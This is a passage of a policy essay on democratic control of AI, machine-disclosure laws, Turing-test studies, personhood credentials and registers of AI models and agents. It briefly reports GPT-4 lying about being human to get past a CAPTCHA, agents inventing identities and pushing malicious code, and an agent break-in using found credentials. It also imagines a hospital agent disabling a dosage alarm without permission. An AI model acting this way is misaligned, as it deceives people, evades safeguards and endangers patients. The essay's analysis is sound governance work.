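Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that the country could put safeguards in place. The second question combined two policies, so someone concerned only about electricity prices could have said yes.

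LAION's petition asked for both democratic control and a sustained pace of research. Based on these results, the American public, at least, seems in 2026 to want democratic control but not the sustained pace.

### The midterms of November 2026

Krueger concludes from the elections and from polls that Americans want a pause on AI itself, not just on data centres. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had built her campaign on a moratorium on data centre construction. Kelly Ayotte, the vulnerable Republican governor of New Hampshire, also called for a moratorium and kept her office.

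The ballot measures are strong evidence that people don't want data centres near them, but only weak evidence about their views on AI. A data centre can raise local power bills whatever it computes, and people who vote against one may still use chatbots. The two governors' races are even weaker evidence, because Democrats won by wide margins across the country and Hinojosa might have won on another issue. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

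No state or district voted on whether to stop training frontier models, so Krueger has to rely on polls to show public support for stopping. In one of them, most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, supported a pause by American companies alone until Congress acts.

The elections did change how politicians see the risk. Members of Congress have now seen a governor lose after a campaign about data centres, and they may not ask which part of the campaign caused the loss. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants a pause on advanced AI to top the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

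### A citizens' assembly

Polls record quick answers to short questions, and in elections people vote on AI together with every other issue. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polling gives only broad indicators of what the public might accept. A citizens' assembly is meant to do better. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot so that the group resembles the whole population, let them hear evidence and debate it, and ask them for recommendations.

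Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want such an assembly for the whole world, independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They say companies and countries would all like to slow down but fear that others won't. They compare this to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if every one of them stays at his post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the others go hungry.

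Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. A company should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that all the others will. If each of five rivals has an 80 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or 33 percent, so the company races. If inspections raise each rival's reliability to 90 percent, the chance becomes 59 percent and the company slows down, even though nobody has been punished.

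That is why Landemore and Tang want assurance before coercion. Assurance requires verification, which embedded evaluators might provide, and a witness every side trusts. Evaluators hired by the companies and working to risk limits the companies set can't be that witness for a rival, let alone for the Chinese government.

The argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a company could gain 12 by racing while the others held back, and less by holding back too, it would race even if it trusted them completely, and only a penalty would stop it. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead that may ruin everybody is worth less than a safe, shared pace. A company that doesn't expect ruin will value the lead more highly, and the assembly's reassurance that the others will hold back would then encourage it to race.

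In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* described how a worldwide process might run. Since time may be short, it would begin with AI companies using their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft within months. Groups would then debate the draft online, with AI helping to moderate. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could amend or replace the text.

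Some companies have experimented with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, drew up principles with about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which in some areas gave less biased answers than the standard one. In 2022 Meta had nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, but Landemore thinks this fell far short of what the company's reach could support. The companies were free to ignore the results of all three experiments, and participants were not asked how fast AI should advance.

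Landemore acknowledges the weaknesses. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and the models that summarise their answers have biases. She cites The Economist's comparison of 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries, which found that many models' answers reflected more extreme values than the average person's. The companies whose pace is in question would also own the systems used in the first stage. The outcome would not be legally binding. She hopes it would gain authority over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has, but that is slow for a technology whose developers measure their leads in months.

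An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes the more basic criticism that research on AI and democracy relies too much on random selection and deliberation. It argues that this research should study the lasting publics that shape what people do together. An assembly meets only for a limited time and, unlike a party or a movement, it can't vote out a government that ignores its advice.

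An assembly would be most useful for deciding how much risk people will accept for how much benefit, a question that neither experts nor polls can answer. It could set the level of danger at which a release should be blocked, leaving evaluators to measure the danger and an agency to handle emergencies. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, is trying to build this kind of deliberation into international talks on AI. Landemore points to Ireland and France as proof that assemblies can handle hard subjects, but in both countries the government had convened the assemblies and was expected to respond. For American AI companies, that role would fall to the US government, which has rejected a slowdown that most American voters say in polls they want.

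## Should machines have to say that they are machines?

Citizens who discuss AI online need to know which of the other speakers are people. Several scholars have therefore proposed laws that would make machines identify themselves. Supporters of a pause often want such a law too. It would restrict finished AI systems only when they converse with people who may take them for human, and it would not stop any research or delay any model.

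### The proposals

*Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) proposed a law requiring machines to disclose that they are machines, seven years before ChatGPT. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, took the idea from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Under his law, designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. This would apply even between machines, so a bot you send to buy a car could detect whether it was negotiating with a person.

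Walsh applied the idea to four cases. A self-driving car might carry special plates or a flashing magenta light, so that other drivers knew it would stop when the traffic light changed. Online poker players would know which opponents were computers, which never tire. When he asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it answered, "I can neither confirm nor deny my current existential status," which came close to breaking the proposed law. Computer-written text was the hardest case. He thought readers might not care whether a computer produced a table of share prices but might want to know if one wrote a match report.

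He conceded that the 1865 act was too strict and that the railways profited from it. But he thought the public deserves a warning while a technology is new, and that society might repeal his law once AI was common. This part of the comparison is weak, because the flag became unnecessary when anybody could see a car coming, but even someone who has used chatbots for years can't see who is on the other end of a phone line.

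The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted much harsher rules. *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (Dennett, 2023) compares machines that pass for human to forged banknotes, which threaten the trust an economy depends on. He wanted to outlaw making counterfeit people and "passing along" those made by others. AI companies would be liable for any misuse of their products, even if they had not been negligent, and executives and technicians could go to prison for life. Generated content would carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that phones and computers would detect and warn users about.

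Some philosophers found this odd coming from Dennett. His "intentional stance" held that it makes sense to treat something as having beliefs and goals whenever that helps to predict its behaviour. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, one reader imagined someone replying that it is useful to treat counterfeit people as real. Another answered that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. That seems right, and the legal proposal doesn't depend on his theory of mind, because a chatbot might have beliefs and still deceive someone about what it is.

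Yuval Noah Harari, who also argues for holding back releases to protect public debate, called mandatory disclosure the first regulation he would suggest (Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*). In a Lisbon talk reported by CFHU, he proposed making it illegal to counterfeit humans. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted 20-year prison terms for technology executives who let bots pass as people. In his 2024 New York Times essay, *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, he welcomes AI systems in classrooms, clinics and many other conversations if they identify themselves. He answers the free-speech objection by saying that freedom of speech is a right for humans, not bots. This overlooks that a person who uses a bot to spread an opinion is also speaking, and a court might well consider that person's rights.

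Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had helped with the pause letter, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that people should have "an absolute right to know" whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. In *Written Testimony*, he also asked for better ways to prove identity online and for common standards for labelling machine-made content, because competing groups were promoting inconsistent ones.

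### Consent, fraud and trust

These authors give several reasons for disclosure, and a rule that serves one of them may do little for another.

The simplest reason for disclosure is consent. People may want to tell a nurse things they would not tell a company's software, or may not want to spend an evening comforting a program. They can't make that choice without knowing what they are talking to. Harari describes a test before GPT-4's release in which the model hired a worker through the site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The worker lost no money, but had agreed to help a person with poor eyesight and was in fact helping a bot get around the website's check.

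Consent also suggests an exception for people who choose to play a story with an AI character. They already know they are talking to a machine, and a reminder in every message would spoil the game.

In fraud, passing a machine off as a person is usually part of a larger deception that is already illegal. A swindler who uses a machine to pose as a lonely widower will not obey a disclosure law. The law could still help prosecutors, who would only have to prove that a machine had posed as a person and would not need to trace the victim's money.

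Trust in public conversation matters even to people who never meet a bot. If anyone online might be a machine, people start to doubt each other. Dennett imagined friends and relatives testing one another with trick questions. Harari argues that a person who debates a disguised propaganda bot can't change its mind and helps it learn to be more persuasive. Disguised bots therefore harm everybody, which justifies a general disclosure rule even when the person in a particular conversation doesn't mind.

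Disclosure does little to address another of Harari's worries, emotional attachment. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with a chatbot called Sarai, which had encouraged him. The company behind Sarai, Replika, openly sells AI companions, so Chail would have learned little from a notice that Sarai was a machine.

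### Can people tell?

If people could reliably recognise machines, there would be no need for a law requiring machines to identify themselves. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have run the best-known tests of whether people can. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each participant talked for five minutes with either a person or a program. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, and real people 67 percent of the time.

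*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder version of the test, closer to the one Alan Turing described in 1950. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen, and then had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Some of the models got only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a persona, a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

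| Program | Students chose it as the human | Online participants chose it as the human | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The interrogators did much worse than chance against GPT-4.5 with its persona. Experience with chatbots did not consistently help. Most interrogators made small talk, which worked poorly. They did best when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions. A witness who did not know something was also more likely to be human, so a model has to answer some questions as if it did not know in order to pass.

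The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, and GPT-4.5 is now an old model. Newer models can probably do at least as well if someone tells them to. *Who are you?* (2026), a review of these tests, stresses that the results depend strongly on the prompt. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, so whoever writes the instructions has a lot of control over whether the model passes, and a law can hold that person responsible.

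People can detect machines slightly more easily in other settings. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73 percent of the time. Nine AI models given the same recordings averaged 45 percent, worse than guessing, and the best scored 63 percent. So people can't yet rely on a general-purpose model to warn them that a speaker is a machine. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real group discussions from ones written by GPT-4o or Llama 3. They picked the real one 61 percent of the time, but their accuracy was close to chance in threads of 16 posts.

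### Do machines admit it when asked?

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Southampton, proposes that a model should always give a clear answer when someone asks whether it is human or an AI. A chatbot may still agree that it is your maths tutor or girlfriend, since a machine can play either role, but it can't truthfully say that it is human. Developers would build this behaviour into the model, through training or a built-in filter, so that it still worked after another company had put the model in its own app or phone line.

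The test covered 7,000 text cases and 42,000 voice cases. Models often disclosed that they were AI when given an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, but did so much less when given a human character to play. An instruction never to admit being an AI could suppress disclosure almost entirely. Disclosure also varied a lot between companies, and between text and voice.

Answers on request depend on people asking, and many won't. In Jones and Bergen's three-way test, interrogators asked directly in only 19 percent of games, even though their task was to find the human. They had some reason not to ask, since they knew that both witnesses would claim to be human. But a customer on the phone to a bank has even less reason to think of asking. Answers on request therefore work best as a backup to a notice at the start.

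Models sometimes give false identities without being told to. According to ifeng, a Chinese news site, the AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had invented false identities while carrying out hacking tasks, and had tried to persuade software developers to accept malicious code. The agents' instructions apparently specified the goal but not the method. A law that punishes only an intention to deceive would be hard to apply here, because the operator might not have intended any deception. Walsh's version, which puts a duty on the designer, would cover this case.

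### What disclosure does to sales and cooperation

Companies have a strong reason not to disclose that their chatbots are machines. In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were those of a financial services company, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as a skilled worker and four times as much as an inexperienced one. Luo and colleagues found that purchases fell by more than 79.7 percent when the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine.

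For every 100 sales the chatbot made when it didn't disclose that it was a machine, it made about 20 when it did, and an inexperienced worker made about 25. Customers thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed that it was a machine, though it was just as competent.

One can read this result as a drawback of disclosure or as an argument for it. If the chatbot was selling something useful, customers who hung up missed out because of their prejudice. But most of the sales depended on customers not knowing something they cared about. No company will voluntarily give up four-fifths of its sales while its competitors keep quiet, so a disclosure rule has to apply to all of them.

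Luo and colleagues also found that the damage was smaller if the chatbot disclosed late or if the customer had used AI before. Late disclosure appeals to sellers, but it defeats the purpose of consent because the customer has already had the conversation. The effect of experience suggests that the damage is smaller today than in 2019, when chatbots followed rigid scripts and few people had spoken to a good one.

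Another experiment from 2019 found that disclosure had a similar drawback outside sales. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. The researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, that their partner was a person or a bot. Bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but only when the partners thought the bots were human. Participants who believed they were playing a bot stayed wary even after it had cooperated for many rounds.

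That bot was an algorithm built for such games, and people might respond differently to today's models. If the effect persists, disclosure could make machines less useful as mediators or negotiators, where both sides would gain from more cooperation. Nobody seems to know how to keep that benefit without deceiving people.

### Labels on arguments

Disclosure puts people off a sales call, and *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also weakens propaganda. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated their support for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes, then read a message in favour of it and rated their support again. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that an expert AI model had written theirs, some were told that a human policy expert had,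 and some got no label.

On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the messages were. Messages with the AI label moved people about 0.1 points more than messages with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Even at the low end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Only older participants seemed to react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

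Gallegos and colleagues chose little-known topics on which people are easy to persuade. Their messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, which readers may judge on their merits. A label might matter more for a moving personal story, since a machine has not lived through one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports mixed results. In one experiment, people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical ones credited to humans. In another, the label hardly mattered when the message matched the reader's personality. This second result is worrying because personal tailoring is what Harari fears.

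A sales caller asks for a stranger's time and trust, and a person who learns that the caller is a machine can hang up. Someone reading a policy message, by contrast, has already seen the argument by the time a label could change anything. So there is good evidence that disclosure lets people refuse a conversation, but much less that it protects them from persuasion. Labels could still help public debate by showing when apparent public support comes from bots. Ten thousand accounts that support a policy look like a popular movement unless each is labeled as a bot.

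### The laws in December 2026

No country has adopted anything as broad as Walsh's law or as severe as Dennett's. The European Union comes closest with Article 50 of its AI Act, which requires providers to design any system that talks directly to people so that it informs them they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for breaching it is the same as the maximum for a developer that refuses an order to withdraw a model.

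Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. For generators already on the market, legislators gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, a realistic fake picture or recording, must say so, with lighter rules for art and satire. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also say that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

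American states have passed narrower laws, mostly about shopping and companionship.

| Law | Who must disclose | When | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of systems that talk to people | By the first interaction | Where it is obvious; some police systems |
| California, BOT Act (2019) | People who use bots deceptively to sell things or influence votes | Before relying on the bot | Any other purpose |
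| California, SB 243 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, always, with reminders every three hours | Customer service, many game characters, simple voice assistants |
| New York, AI companion law (2025) | Operators of AI companions | At the start, then every three hours of continuous use | Customer service and work tools |
| Maine, chatbot law (2025) | Businesses that use chatbots with consumers | If a reasonable consumer could be misled | Where nobody would be misled |
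| Utah, AI disclosure law (2024, amended 2025) | Businesses and licensed professionals | When a consumer clearly asks; unprompted in high-risk professional services | Most dealings in which nobody asks |
| China, labelling rules (2025) | Providers of generated content, and platforms | On the content, visibly and in its hidden data | Users may get output without the visible label if they accept responsibility for it |
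| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers of chatbots that simulate a personality and emotional contact | During use, prominently | Services without emotional interaction |

California's BOT Act shows how much requiring intent can narrow a law. It applies only if someone uses a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the conversation, in order to make a sale or sway a vote. It doesn't cover a bot that befriends lonely people for some other purpose. SB 243 covers some of these bots and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

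Utah's law is closest to what Gausen and colleagues recommend, since it relies mainly on an honest answer when someone clearly asks whether they are talking to a machine. China goes furthest in requiring content to be marked. In draft rules on human-like AI from December 2025, its regulators also proposed pop-up reminders for users who seemed to be growing dependent, and a suggestion to take a break after two hours. These measures address attachment more directly than telling users that they are talking to a machine.

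The EU's exception for cases where it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine may cause the most trouble. In 2019, a pop-up chat on a bank's website was obviously run by a machine because it wrote badly. If models write like people, almost nothing in the conversation makes this obvious, and a cautious company should assume that the exception does not apply. Gausen and colleagues add that the EU and Californian laws give little guidance on what good disclosure would be in a live conversation. A person who is only half paying attention is more likely to take in a spoken sentence at the start of a call than a line in the terms of service.

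### Who ignores the rule, and who stops noticing it

The people with the worst intentions will not disclose that their callers are machines. They can download an open-weight model, retrain it to insist that it is human, and call from a country that doesn't enforce the law. A disclosure rule might even help them a little, because it would give people good reason to assume that a caller who doesn't disclose is human. Suppose that of 100 calls from strangers, 60 come from people, 36 from machines run by law-abiding companies, and 4 from machines run by swindlers. Without the rule, a caller has a 40 percent chance of being a machine. With the rule, the companies' 36 machines are identified, and only 4 of the remaining 64 callers, or about 6 percent, are machines.

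That doesn't make the rule a bad one, since the public would be right far more often than before. But phone companies and platforms would have to look for machines that don't disclose what they are, as banks look for forged notes. Dennett would have made AI companies liable for what others do with their products, which would give them a reason to make it hard to disguise a machine as a person. Developers of open weights could hardly meet that standard, so his proposal would probably end the publication of strong open models.

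Gausen and colleagues also point out that labels in an interface lose their effect as users get used to them, and that a company building on someone else's model can leave them out. A law that requires constant reminders could make users even more likely to ignore them. A spoken sentence at the start of a call is harder to miss than a grey label, and Walsh imagined one that also let the caller press 1 to speak to a person instead. That option might do more for consent than the notice itself, since a patient who is told that a machine answers the clinic's only telephone line still has no alternative.

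Much communication is partly human and partly machine. Someone may dictate three points and let a model write the letter, or copy a chatbot's jokes into a dating app. A call centre worker may read out suggestions from a screen. If every trace of AI required a label, most office email would soon carry one, and readers would learn nothing from it. Walsh admitted that he did not know where to draw the line for text. He had also once mistaken a person's work for a machine's. He was explaining to a friend how a self-service checkout might recognise fruit by colour and shape when the friend pointed out a camera display behind him, where a human operator was identifying the fruit.

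The line is easier to draw for conversation than for writing. People in a conversation care most about whether a person will read or hear their reply and can be moved by it. A man who lets a model polish his letter will still read the answer himself. If he lets the model reply for him all night, his correspondent is talking to a machine, even if he wrote its instructions. A disclosure rule based on who is listening would exempt most AI-assisted writing and still cover the cases that troubled Walsh, Dennett and Harari. The EU's exception for text with a responsible human editor follows a similar principle.

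### Proving that you are a person

Dennett's comparison with money supports a different policy from requiring machines to identify themselves. He admired the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that stops scanners and copiers from reproducing banknotes. The pattern is printed on genuine notes, and forgers do not have to mark theirs. The equivalent for conversation would be to give real people something that machines can't easily get.

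*Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, describes a way for people to prove to a website that they are real without giving their names. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then signs a secret key on that person's phone. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid key without revealing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever that person visits, so it can limit each person to one account and keep out anyone it has banned. The pseudonym is different on every other site, so two websites that compare their records can't tell that they have the same visitor.

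The credential limits how many fake accounts a person can run, but it does not show who is typing. Its holder can let a model write every post, or rent the credential to a spammer. If people rented out credentials for $20 each, a campaign with 10,000 fake accounts would cost $200,000, when today it might cost almost nothing. This would deter many advertisers but few governments.

People lose privacy mostly when the credential is issued. To give each person only one, the issuer has to recognise people it has seen before, which means checking documents or bodies. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises for this purpose. If iris data leaks, people can't change their irises as they would a password. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting such data, and Hong Kong's privacy regulator did the same that May.

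Even with perfect cryptography, the issuer decides who counts as a person online. Refugees without papers might not get a credential, and a government could withhold one from a dissident. If most websites required a credential, reading and writing anonymously would depend on permission from a few institutions. Adler and colleagues saw this danger and wanted several competing issuers. But one person could then collect a credential from each issuer, which would weaken the limit on how many each person can hold.

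A credential showing that a caller is human would also not protect a mother from someone who imitates her daughter's voice, since the caller may well be a real person. She needs proof that the caller is her daughter. Russell asked for better authentication to protect specific people from this kind of impersonation. Family members can prove who they are with an agreed password, which needs no issuer.

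Proof of personhood is most useful where the number of people matters, as in petitions, public consultations and online votes. A site could ask for it there but not in ordinary conversation. For ordinary conversation, a disclosure duty puts the burden on whoever runs the machine and requires nothing of the people involved. Officials can enforce that duty only if they can find out who runs the machine, which is one reason for proposals to give AI agents identifiers and list them in a public register.

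## What would public registers of AI systems achieve?

A register is an official list of developers, models, systems or agents, with certain facts about each. Although joining one doesn't stop anybody's work, a register can help officials enforce a ban by showing them who is building what, and it can help safety testers find models that nobody has brought to them.

A register of AI systems could identify who should receive an order to pause a training run or withdraw a model. Company registers serve a similar purpose. A company usually has to name someone who will accept legal papers on its behalf, so that a court or regulator can start a case against it. If the entries are public, outsiders can also check what companies say about their products. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments already keep registers of medicines, hazardous chemicals,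 nuclear materials and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

### Registering developers

New York opened registration for large AI developers on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act requires a company to register if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

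The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* reproduces a section that bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts for officials. A private company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more, so Anthropic's entry may name no owners now that its shares are on the market.

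The public will see a list of the developers that have filed, but not their contact details. The statement will not identify the models a company is training, so officials could use it to contact the company about a pause but would need other reports to find out which models to include.

A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, roughly what the smallest company covered by the law earns in a minute. The state also has few people to pursue companies that file late. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made that hire only in September. The attorney general was still hiring for a new AI enforcement unit in November.

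Registering companies has a big advantage over registering models, because a company keeps its name and address while it replaces its models every few months.

### Registering models

Four months after the 2023 pause letter, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a register of models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). The register would start with models slightly more capable than GPT-4. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the model itself.

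This proposal would penalize customers as well as developers. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so a bank or hospital would ask for proof of registration before buying one. A developer that filed false information could lose its registration, and with it the right to sell the model, which would hurt a large company far more than a penalty of $1,000 a day.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called more broadly for developers to register key information about frontier systems and their datasets throughout a system's life, and for governments to monitor the use of supercomputers. Hadfield and colleagues would require registration before anyone deploys or uses a model, and McKernon and colleagues before public deployment. The timing matters because a register that lists models only at public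 release can help officials control releases, but can't help them pause a training run they haven't heard of. It would also miss models used only internally, which sometimes have fewer safeguards than public ones, as Narayan notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act handles this better. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission must then publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk.

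### Registering uses

Most of the EU's registration rules are based on a system's purpose. Anyone who sells an AI system for a high-risk use, such as sorting job applications, grading students or assessing creditworthiness, must enter it in an EU database. The entry includes the provider's name, the system's purpose and whether it is still on the market. Anyone can read most entries, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

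These rules will not apply for another year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

Some companies sell a system in a high-risk area but decide that it poses little risk, for example because it only does a small clerical task. The Commission wanted to free these companies from registering. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that legislators refused, although they simplified the entries. The refusal was sensible, because without registration nobody could look up the claim of a company that wrongly exempts itself and challenge it.

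China registers algorithms that may influence the public, including recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a feed, and systems that generate text or pictures. A provider must file its name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The regulator publishes the basic details. Providers that don't file can face a warning, a suspension of updates and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. Chatbots and other generative services offered to the public need a separate, stricter registration, and the regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024.

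### Identifiers for agents

If an AI agent empties a bank account, a register entry for its model won't show which copy of the model did it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual instances, such as one chat session or one agent working for one customer. They compare this to aviation, where investigators need to know about a particular Boeing 747 as well as about the type. Someone dealing with an agent could use its identifier to find out who runs it, whether it has passed any safety certification, and whom to contact if it malfunctions.

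A customer might ask an AI agent to book a flight, and the company running the agent could attach a signed identifier to its requests. The airline would check the signature and accept the booking. If the agent then made 400 bookings instead of one, the airline would block that identifier and contact the company, without shutting out other customers who use the same model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Hadfield and others, adds ways to tie an agent to a legally responsible person and to reverse its actions, as a bank can sometimes reverse a transfer.

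No general law punishes people for running an agent without an identifier. Websites could pressure them to use one by refusing unidentified agents or limiting what those agents may do. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile when agents can have large effects, such as by spending money or contacting people.

Identifiers help most with agents that malfunction openly and much less with agents that are hiding. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents got in with login details they had found, and they would probably not have identified themselves as part of an OpenAI test. But if OpenAI had given every agent its own identifier and recorded it with each outside connection, investigators could have traced the commands more quickly.

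| Register | What people enter | Who can read it | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's list of developers | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | The state; the public sees who has filed | $1,000 a day |
| National model register (proposed) | Size, training, data, known abilities | The government | Nobody may use the model |
| EU database of high-risk uses | Provider, purpose, status | Mostly everyone | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
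| China's algorithm filings | Provider, field of use, self-assessment | Basic details are public | Warning, suspended updates, up to 100,000 yuan |
| Agent identifiers (proposed) | Who runs the agent, certifications, contact | Anyone the agent deals with | Websites may refuse the agent |

### One entry and one incident

The example below again uses Heron, the imagined model that a regulator held back until its developer had fixed a weakness. Most of the fields come from the list that McKernon and colleagues recommend. The entries and the division between public and confidential fields are invented.

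| Field | Heron's entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name, owners, head office | Everyone |
| Urgent contact | An engineer and two deputies | Government |
| Weights | Closed | Everyone |
| Compute | 8 × 10^25 operations in the main run, 3 × 10^25 in later training | Government |
| Training data | Amount, types and sources | Government |
| Hardware | 60,000 chips in two data centres | Government |
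| Security | How the company protects the weights | Government |
| Tests | Failed the first review, passed the second | Everyone; details to government |
| Functions | Writing, coding, work as an agent | Everyone |
| Related models | Two smaller models from the same training run | Everyone |
| Monitoring | How the company looks for misuse after release | Government |
| Status | On sale | Everyone |

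Heron's main training run alone falls below New York's threshold of 10^26 operations. But the definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* also include computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This brings Heron's total to 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers it.

Some months after Heron's release, a hospital in Albany is using it to manage drug orders. The agent switches off a dosage alarm without permission, and two patients become seriously ill. A hospital engineer looks up Heron in the register and calls the developer. The hospital's log includes the agent's identifier, so the developer can find the right session among millions.

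By noon on Tuesday, the developer has good reason to believe that it lost control of the model and that people were hurt. This makes the event a critical safety incident under New York law, and the developer has 72 hours, until noon on Friday, to report it. If the developer finds that other patients are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The hospital can also report the incident, because the state accepts reports from the public.

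The developer's report can be very short. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* section requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't require the developer to say where else the model is running, so if Heron manages drugs in 200 other hospitals, the office would have to get their names from the developer.

The office can pass the report to other agencies. Narayan suggests that it also share reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. But the office can't recall Heron, because the RAISE Act doesn't give it that power.

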